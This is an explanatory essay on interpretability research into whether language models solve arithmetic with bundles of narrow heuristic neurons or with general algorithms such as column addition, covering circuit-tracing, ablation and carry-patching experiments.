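# Heuristic Bundles and General Algorithms in What Neural Networks Learn from Easy Problems

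## What separates a heuristic bundle from a general algorithm

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the program's outputs match a set of worked examples. Training does not specify how the network should get from question to answer. A network that has learned to add three-digit numbers may have acquired something like the method children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length, or it may have acquired many narrow rules that together cover three-digit numbers.

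The difference matters in practice because people can often supply correct answers only for the easier problems in a field, so a developer trains a model on those and then uses it on problems that people can't mark. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe the usual experimental version, easy-to-hard generalization, in which experimenters provide labels for an easy set of examples but not for a hard set, and hope that what the model learns on the easy set carries over. The experimenters have the answers to the hard set and use them to score the model at the end, but in the real case nobody has those answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that one cannot directly measure generalization to a task if one cannot evaluate performance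 on it. They are worried about AI systems that do safety research. A developer might train such a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design good new ones. They suggest either getting better at grading the hard task or understanding generalization well enough to predict it. Knowing what kind of solution a network has learned would help with the prediction.

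Experiments on language models give mixed results on how much training on easy problems helps with hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, cite earlier work in which training on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. But in their own experiments, the gains were mostly at neighboring levels of difficulty and shrank as the gap widened, and in some cases the model did worse than before the extra training. The questions people rated as hard were also only weakly related to the ones models got wrong, so a problem that is easy to check may not be easy for the model. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the usual test sets make the methods look better than they are, and none of the techniques they tried worked reliably on data built to resemble real use.

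These studies measure how far success carries over from easy problems to harder ones, but they don't show what the models learned. Arithmetic is good for studying this because anyone can compute the right answer to problems of any size.

### Column addition and a bundle of rules

A task is a rule that assigns a correct answer to every problem in some family, and an instance is one problem from that family. For example, addition is a task and 347 + 285 is an instance. Instances get harder as their size increases. Size means the number of digits or operands in addition, the length of the list in sorting, and the length of the path in deciding whether a chain of links joins two points.

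School addition works column by column from the right. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, splits it into two jobs, adding the digits that share a position and carrying a one where necessary. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the digits in column $i$, counting from zero at the ones column, and $c_i$ for the carry that comes into that column, with $c_0 = 0$. The answer digit and the next carry are then

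$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer for every instance of a task, whatever its size. Column addition is an example. To add 347 and 285, we start with the ones column, where 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 632. Each column has ten possible top digits, ten possible bottom digits and two possible carries, so a table of 200 cases is enough to do every step. A longer sum uses the same table more times.

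The other kind of solution is a heuristic bundle, a set of many heuristics whose separate votes add up to an answer. A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to a pattern in the input by favoring certain answers, and it is right for only some inputs. For example, one heuristic might apply when the first number is between 340 and 349 and the second is between 280 and 289, and add a point to every answer from 620 to 638. Another might apply when the last digits are 7 and 5, and add a point to every answer ending in 2. A third might apply when the last two digits are 47 and 85, and add a point to every answer ending in 32. For 347 + 285, the answers 622 and 532 each get two points, while 632 gets three and is chosen. Enough such rules can cover every sum below 1,000. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call this a "bag of heuristics" and report finding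 one in several language models, on problems whose numbers and results stayed between 0 and 1,000.

For 1,347 + 2,285, the toy bundle's rules about final digits still apply and correctly favor answers ending in 32. No rule covers the thousands, so the rules don't determine the rest of the answer.

A shortcut is any solution that gives the right answers on the training problems but is not the rule that defines the task. A heuristic bundle that answers all its training problems correctly is a shortcut, but a shortcut can also be an orderly procedure. For example, column addition that stops after three columns carries correctly and repeats the same step each time, but it returns 632 for 1,347 + 2,285 instead of 3,632. Real networks have limited memory and a limited number of layers, so each one fails when problems get large enough. It is therefore fair to say a network has learned a general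 algorithm if it fails only because it runs out of memory or layers.

### Why right answers on easy problems do not settle it

There are 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers, zero included, whose sum is below 1,000. A table with one entry for each pair, column addition, and a good enough heuristic bundle would all give the correct sum for every pair, so no score computed from their outputs can distinguish them. Testers normally hold some problems back from training, which reveals a pure table because it has no entries for those pairs. This doesn't reveal a heuristic bundle, because a rule about ranges or last digits covers the held-back pairs as well as the others.

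Philosophers know the general form of this difficulty from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply to language models. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defines an operation "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

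All the sums this person has ever done fit quus as well as they fit plus. More examples would only move the point at which the two functions could start to differ. Strictly speaking, any function that fits the observed examples is a valid way to extend them, as *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) notes.

He and Wu (2026) prove in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* that being right on small inputs can guarantee being right on larger ones, depending on what the learner uses to decide. If its decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count, then for every training size there is another learner that behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce but gives a different answer on some longer input. If its decisions depend only on a fixed, finite set of situations, then there is a finite size such that any learner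 of this kind that is right on all inputs up to that size is right on every input its memory can hold. Column addition is an example of the second kind. Its 200 cases all occur in short sums, and none of them depends on the column's number.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because it assumes a learner of the restricted kind, and ordinary networks aren't guaranteed to be one. He and Wu report that a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was at chance by length 50. So the difference between a heuristic bundle and a general algorithm shows up on larger or rarer inputs and inside the network.

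### The parts of a transformer and the tools for examining it

Transformers, the design behind current language models, process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or whole numbers. The choice of token matters for arithmetic because, for example, the Llama-3 models treat every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so they receive 347 as one symbol with no separate digits to line up in columns.

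The network keeps a running state for each token, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. It passes these states through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's state to another's, for example from the two operands to the equals sign. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's state separately, and its units are the MLP neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the output of this part as a sum over neurons:

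$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i H_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad H_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the incoming state, $\mathbf{k}_i$ is the pattern neuron $i$ responds to, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector the neuron adds to the state, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. This form suits a heuristic well because $\mathbf{k}_i$ can represent a condition and $\mathbf{v}_i$ can push the output toward certain answers when that condition is met. After the last layer, the network converts the final state into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then into probabilities.

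Researchers use a few tools to find out what these parts do. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the carry, from the network's internal activity. Ablation switches a component off, by setting its activity to zero, to an average value, or to its activity on some other input, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on the original problem, one on an altered problem, and one in which the experimenter replaces a single component's activity with its activity from the other run. The change in the output measures that component's causal effect. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see whether the behavior survives,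 though *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, warns that the result depends on the kind of ablation used.

### Three tests

**Larger and rarer instances.** The obvious test is to give the network problems it did not see in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution problems. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. As Barman and colleagues stress, adding digits makes the input larger but does not change the rule, so a network that has learned addition should still get the right answer. The networks they trained mostly did not. One small language model, trained on numbers of up to six digits, got about 95 percent of sums right in that range, 16 percent with one or two more digits, and none with three or four more.

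Rare problems of ordinary size can be as revealing as larger ones. When two numbers are added, a column passes along an incoming carry only if its two digits add up to exactly nine, which happens one time in ten with random digits. In 555 + 448, the carry from the ones column passes through every other column and gives 1,003. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) identifies these cascades as the hardest cases in addition. The chance that five given columns in a row all add up to nine is one in 100,000, so a random test set will contain hardly any such cases, and a network that fails on all of them can still score close to 100 percent. Similarly, the transformers in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced connections almost perfectly in random networks of 20 points but failed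 when the 20 points formed two plain chains of ten.

Failing this test is good evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show what. Barman and colleagues concede that longer numbers test both the ability to represent the number and the ability to apply the procedure. Success is evidence only up to the largest size tested. The test also requires someone who knows the answers, and in the supervision problem no such person is available.

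An algorithm produces intermediate quantities on its way to the answer, and one can test whether a network uses them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes such a test for a network that adds three numbers. If the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, some part of it should hold the first subtotal. Replacing that subtotal with one from another problem should change the answer by exactly the difference between the two subtotals.

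For column addition, the quantity to replace is the carry. In 342 + 285 = 627, the ones column produces no carry, but in 347 + 285 it does. If the supposed carry signal from the second problem is patched into the first, the network should answer 637, with only the tens digit changed, increasing by one. Changing to any other answer does not count as success. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applies this standard.

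Even 637 would not be conclusive, because the component might hold the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry. That digit is 3 in 347 + 285 = 632, and copying it across also gives 637. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes what was probably such a case, in which a supposed carry signal always changed together with the tens digit. A better donor is 347 + 275 = 622, which has a carry out of the ones column but the same tens digit as 627. Patching in a true carry signal from this sum would still produce 637, while copying the tens digit would leave the answer at 627.

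Quirke and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and found that changing only the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B, a general-purpose language model, and found that probes could read the carry from the model's activity. But activation patching never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs of problems, and a more elaborate way of swapping the carry did so in at most one case in eight. So a network does not necessarily use a quantity that probes can read from it. Dalton does not conclude that the model has no carry, since the swaps may have targeted the wrong place or missed the form in which the model stores it. A network could also fail a test for the school method while running a different general algorithm, such as the left-to-right one that Quirke and colleagues found.

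A general algorithm reuses the same steps across inputs. Column addition, for example, applies the same step in the second column and in the ninth, whereas a heuristic bundle applies different rules as the numbers change. One way to tell them apart is therefore to check whether a network uses the same mechanism on different inputs, but this comparison can easily mistake a bundle for an algorithm or an algorithm for a bundle.

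Circuits with different components can still carry out the same procedure. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different components, but those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. To tell whether circuits carry out different procedures, researchers therefore need to test them on each other's inputs, not just compare their components.

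Shared components don't imply a general algorithm either. Naganna and colleagues found a compact set of neurons that three Llama-3 models use for the same arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. But these are heuristic neurons, which respond to features such as number ranges and remainders, and all the numbers tested were below 1,000. Changing the format doesn't make the numbers any larger, so the same heuristic bundle can work in any number of formats. Reuse across problem sizes and rare patterns would be evidence for a general algorithm, for example if the components that handle a carry in a three-digit sum also handled one in the middle of a nine-digit sum.

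## How rule-like neurons combine to answer arithmetic questions

The most detailed evidence for a heuristic bundle in language models comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who traced how models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They studied GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B (both 2024), focusing most closely on Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. None of these models had extra training on arithmetic, so they learned whatever method they use by predicting ordinary text.

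Each prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and the equals sign. The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the experimenters kept only problems whose answer is also a single token, so answers go up to at most 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. Division answers drop any fraction, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. On these problems, Llama3-8B gets 97 percent of additions right, 96 percent of subtractions, 84 percent of multiplications and 92 percent of divisions.

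Using only numbers that are single tokens makes the analysis much simpler, because the whole answer 158 has one logit and the experimenters can measure how much each component raises or lowers it. But Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that split numbers into digits, as the school method requires, might work differently. The study also leaves out sums like 1,347 + 2,285, so it doesn't show what the same neurons do on larger problems.

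### From the whole model to a circuit

To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. For "226 - 68 =", they replaced the activity of one MLP or attention head at a time with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. With $r$ for the original answer, $r'$ for the other one, and $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities before and after the replacement, the effect is

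$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1.$$

Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3. The first fraction is 5 and the second is 3, so their average is 4 and the effect is 3. A component that changes neither probability has an effect of 0.

The experimenters averaged this effect over 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. This reduces noise, but the circuit they found is the one behind correct answers, so they could have missed components that matter mainly when the model answers incorrectly.

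In Llama3-8B, most of the MLPs mattered but very few attention heads did. Three heads serve all four operations, copying information to the equals sign from the first number, the operator and the second number respectively. Blocking information from reaching those three positions beforehand made no difference, so the equals sign receives information about each symbol on its own. By then, the first MLP has added some useful facts about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers ending in 8.

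The MLPs in the second half of the network combine the two numbers at the equals sign. Probes trained to identify the answer from 1,000 possibilities succeed only at that position, and only from about layer 16 onward.

To check that they had found the right components, the experimenters replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all the arithmetic prompts. They then computed a score called faithfulness, which is the share of the model's behavior that the circuit preserves:

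$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. $NL(c)$ is this ratio when only the circuit $c$ works normally, $NL(M)$ is the ratio for the whole model, and $NL(\emptyset)$ is the ratio when every component is fixed at its average. $NL(M)$ is always 1 because the model gets all these prompts right. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model with every component ablated.

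The Llama3-8B circuit scored 0.96 on average. Multiplication was the hardest operation to capture. Its circuit scored 0.90 and used 20 attention heads, compared with six for each of the other operations.

Nikankin and colleagues take the average to mean that the circuit accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance, but the average is calculated from logits, not from the number of correct answers. If $NL(\emptyset)$ were 0.5, for instance, a faithfulness of 0.96 would correspond to an $NL$ of 0.98, which the circuit could reach even if the correct answer's logit were often slightly below the highest one.

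The score also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested this on a well-known circuit for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Replacing activity with its value on other inputs gave systematically lower scores than replacing it with an average, and averaging over more examples raised the score. So 0.96 is good evidence that the circuit contains most of what matters, but the exact figure doesn't mean much.

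### Neurons as keys and values

Each MLP in Llama3-8B has thousands of neurons, too many to interpret as a whole, so Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons and found that very few had much effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 across the 16 layers that write the answer. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits.

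To interpret these neurons, they borrowed an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which compares neurons to entries in a lookup table. A neuron's key is the pattern it responds to, and its value is the vector it adds. Geva and colleagues took 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to text that broke off after a range of times. In the upper layers, the values tended to favor words that could plausibly come next.

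An MLP returns many entries at once and adds them together, unlike a real lookup table. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token in the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron in it. In arithmetic, a layer can therefore produce an answer that none of its neurons promotes above all others.

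In arithmetic, the key should be a pattern in the operands, and the value should raise the scores of numbers that could be the answer. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands to see its key. They used the logit lens to see its value. This technique treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final state and converts it into a score for each token. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 - 68 = 158.

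### From small boosts to 158

Nikankin and colleagues looked through many such plots and identified several types of heuristic. The last column gives example conditions for each type.

| Type | When the neuron responds | Does 226 - 68 = 158 fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operand range | One of the numbers lies in some interval | Yes, for a first number between 200 and 250 |
| Result range | The answer lies in some interval | Yes, for an answer between 150 and 180 |
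| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Yes, for an even first number; no, for an answer divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | Yes, for a second number ending in 8 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | No |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated values | No, since this type is defined only for division |

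A neuron can respond to the size of the answer before the model has computed it exactly. For example, about 230 minus about 70 is about 160, which is enough to place the result between 150 and 180. Similarly, subtracting a number ending in 8 from a larger one ending in 6 gives an answer ending in 8, whatever the other digits are.

The experimenters also distinguish direct heuristics from indirect ones. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers, and its value favors the answers that fit. For example, an addition neuron in layer 31 responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and the numbers it favors most are 254, 255, 253 and 256. An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the numbers, so it can't narrow down the answer much, but its value often holds information that later layers can use. For example, an addition neuron in layer 16 responds when the numbers are below 100, but the tokens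 it favors most are 922, 169 and 322, which would be useless as answers.

A direct heuristic raises the logit of 158 only slightly, and it raises the logits of many other answers as well. A made-up example shows how these small increases can still add up to make 158 the top answer. Suppose three rules apply to 226 - 68: the answer is between 150 and 180, its tens digit is 5, and it ends in 8. Suppose also that four neurons implement each rule, that each neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule, and that all logits start out equal. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 fits all three rules, and its logit rises by 6. Twenty numbers, such as 157, 168 and 258, fit only two of the rules, and their logits rise by 4.

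So 158 ranks first, but its probability is only 11 percent because there are so many other candidates. With ten neurons for each rule instead of four, its logit is 5 points above the next highest and its probability is 87 percent. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a few dozen weak and imprecise neurons can produce a confident answer.

### Matching neurons to rules

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that matches neurons to the rules they implement. For a given neuron and rule, it lists all $k$ prompts that fit the rule, then finds the $k$ prompts on which the neuron contributes most. The contribution is the neuron's activity for an indirect heuristic, and for a direct one it is that activity multiplied by the score that the neuron's value gives to the correct answer. If the two lists overlap by at least 60 percent, the neuron counts as implementing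 the rule. A neuron can match several rules. They classified 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

That figure is weaker evidence for some rules than for others. Half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron that has nothing to do with evenness would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50 percent, which is close to the threshold. For a rule that covers one prompt in a hundred, the chance overlap is only 1 percent, so reaching 60 percent is strong evidence. The experimenters had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they estimated by hand how many neurons the threshold misclassified and set it accordingly.

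People also chose the list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to impose their own abstractions on a model, and that the remaining 9 percent of neurons may follow patterns nobody recognized. A neuron may also match a familiar rule quite well even though a different description would fit it better. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B as groups that each compute the sum's position in a repeating cycle.

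### Knocking out the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly lower accuracy on problems that the rule applies to. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that did not, all of which the model normally gets right. They set the activity of all the neurons for that rule to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 percent. For most rules, it fell less on the prompts that did not fit.

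After a drop of 29 points, about two thirds of the answers are still right. The experimenters give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't affect the prompts they miss. Several unrelated rules also apply to each prompt, so the others can often make up for a missing one. A procedure in which each step depends on the result of the last would be more fragile. If column addition lost the step that passes on carries, every sum with a carry would come out wrong.

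In a second experiment, the researchers started from a prompt instead of a rule. For a prompt such as 226 - 68, they listed the rules that should apply, given the two numbers and the correct answer, and ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. In the Llama models, this reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

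Some of the damage in experiments that set activity to zero may come from putting the network into an unusual state, since, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The comparison with zeroing the same number of other neurons helps, because that should be about as unnatural.

I find the second experiment more convincing because it uses the rules alone to predict which neurons a particular answer depends on.

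 The rules also had to be the right ones for that prompt, since ablating other heuristic neurons did much less harm.

### Why the bundle sometimes fails

Llama3-8B still gets some of these small problems wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. Too few neurons might have rules that fit the problem, or enough neurons might fit but support the correct answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

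The prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But the heuristic neurons' combined boost to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower on these prompts. A neuron can contribute too little because it doesn't respond to a prompt that fits its rule, or because its value gives the correct answer a low score even when it does respond.

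This is weak evidence because the difference was slight and the sample small. The comparison also covers only the neurons' support for the correct answer. The model errs when a wrong answer has a higher logit than the correct one, so it would help to know how much the same neurons raised the logit of that wrong answer. The comparison doesn't separate errors by kind either, for example by whether the problem involved a carry.

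Still, the result suggests that a larger bundle is not necessarily more accurate. In the made-up example above, adding neurons helped because every new neuron favored 158 as much as the old ones did. A neuron that responds weakly, or that favors 157 more than 158, makes the bundle larger without making it more accurate.

### Whether another method came first

A model might learn one method early in training and replace it later. To look for this, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved and published at many points during its 143,000 training steps. They began at step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and took one copy every 10,000 steps after that.

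The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier point, some neurons followed rules that they would later lose, but the neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for 79 percent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution, averaged over the copies. The experimenters repeated the second knockout experiment on each copy, using 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time. If a separate method had been producing the answers early on, it should have kept working without these neurons.

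There is no sign of an earlier competing method from step 23,000 onward. The study did not examine the first 16 percent of training, although the model could do little arithmetic then. A bigger problem is that Pythia-6.9B never became good at arithmetic. By the end of training it got only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right. It got 75 percent of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The study therefore shows a bundle growing steadily in a weak model, but not whether a model that mastered arithmetic would keep its bundle or replace it.

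### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a different method and found a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million units, called features, that are more specialized than neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

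"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

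The school method gets the 9 in 95 by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. The network doesn't have to work out the carry separately, because its rough estimate of the sum already settles the tens digit. But the estimate has to be accurate enough. If it were 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten.

The two pathways also differ in how well they could extend to larger problems. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a complete table of one-digit sums gives the correct last digit for numbers of any size. The rough pathway is not guaranteed to extend this way, because its estimate would have to be within about five of the true sum even for six-digit numbers. A bundle can therefore fail on large problems even if one part of it is fully general.

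The last-digit feature also affects predictions outside plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number counts from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

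The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People explain addition this way in the model's training text, but the explanation doesn't match the pathways that the researchers traced. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses a general algorithm.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that even on short prompts it captures only a fraction of the computation. Some other process could therefore have contributed to the answer 95 without appearing in the trace.

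### The same neurons in symbols, stories and code

Naganna and colleagues found in July 2026 that the heuristic neurons work in word problems and Python code as well as in arithmetic written in symbols. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, all from 2024. Accuracy varied widely with the format. The smallest model got 21 percent of multiplications right in symbols, 48 percent in word problems and 73 percent in code.

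For each format, the experimenters ranked neurons by their effect on the answer and looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. They then kept only shared neurons in the second half of the network and ablated the rest. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. Ablating the shared neurons instead quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

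The rule labels on these neurons varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were common to all three formats for addition, and the matching program found a rule for 594 of them. Only 54 percent had exactly the same types of rule in every format, and the average over the four operations was 31 percent. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance. Some neurons may really respond to different patterns in different formats, or their scores may be close to the 60 percent threshold, above it in some formats and below it in others.

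Copying the shared neurons' activity from a successful run into a failed one repaired nearly all errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activity repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But the copied neurons include the ones that write the answer, so the copy may carry over an answer the successful run had already worked out. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for example when the model picked out the numbers from a story.

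## How looking one digit ahead limits addition

Llama3-8B can produce 158 in one step because 158 is a single token. Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma models use a separate token for each digit, so they write 1, then 5, then 8. This makes addition harder, because the first digit of a sum can depend on every column to its right.

### Carries run against the order of writing

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write out the exact procedure for adding $k$ numbers. Let $n_{j,i}$ be the digit of number $j$ in column $i$, counting from zero at the ones column. Then

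$$t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} n_{j,i}, \qquad T_i = t_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{T_i}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

with $c_0 = 0$. Here $t_i$ is the sum of the digits in the column, $T_i$ includes the incoming carry, $s_i$ is the answer digit, and the brackets mean rounding down. With two operands, this is the school method. With more, the carry can be larger than 1.

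In 147 + 255 = 402, the carry from the ones column raises the tens from 9 to 10, so the tens column also carries 1 and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Adding from right to left finds the 4 last because each column needs the carry from the one before, but a model that writes its answer one digit at a time from the left has to write the 4 first. Unless it writes out its working, it must compute the whole chain of carries inside its layers before it writes the first digit, and the same is true of multiplication.

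Writing the answer from right to left would avoid this. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies language models that can fill in an answer's digits in any order, explains that once the digit to the right is in place, that digit and the two operand digits above it determine the next carry. For example, if the operand digits sum to nine, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and another went out, and a 9 means that there was no carry.

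### The one-digit rule

Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models estimate each carry from the next column alone. Their rule doesn't use the actual carry into that column, only the range it could lie in. The lowest possible value is 0, and they take the highest to be $c_{max}(k) = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, which is what a column of $k$ nines passes on. The rule then picks the carry into column $i$ at random from two candidates:

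$$c_i^h \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + c_{max}(k)}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}.$$

With two operands, $c_{max}$ is 1. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. Both 13 and 14 produce a carry of 1, so the candidate carries agree and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, the only ambiguous column sum with two operands. The candidate carries are 0 and 1, so the rule writes 3 or 4 with equal probability.

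The first version of the paper tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on numbers from 100 to 899. It trained linear probes to predict each digit of the answer from what the models had worked out before writing the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes predicted the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. They predicted the ones digit correctly less than 24 percent of the time in every layer, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

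Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the two models do not use the ones column at this stage. But the ones column affects the first digit only through its carry, and a model could represent whether there is a carry without representing the ones digit. The stronger evidence comes from five sets of 100 problems, each with a different pattern of carries. The table gives first-digit accuracy for each set.

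| Carry pattern | Example | Tens digits sum to | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | less than 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | less than 9 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | more than 9 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
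| No carry, but the tens sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma make nearly all their mistakes where the rule can't determine the carry, but they still do better on these problems than guessing would. Without information from the ones column, a model couldn't distinguish the third pattern from the fifth. If it predicted a carry in 60 percent of these problems, it would get 60 percent of one set right and 40 percent of the other. The two accuracies would add up to 100 percent for any other share too. Mistral's add up to 148 percent and Gemma's to 167 percent, so the ones column must have some influence on the first digit.

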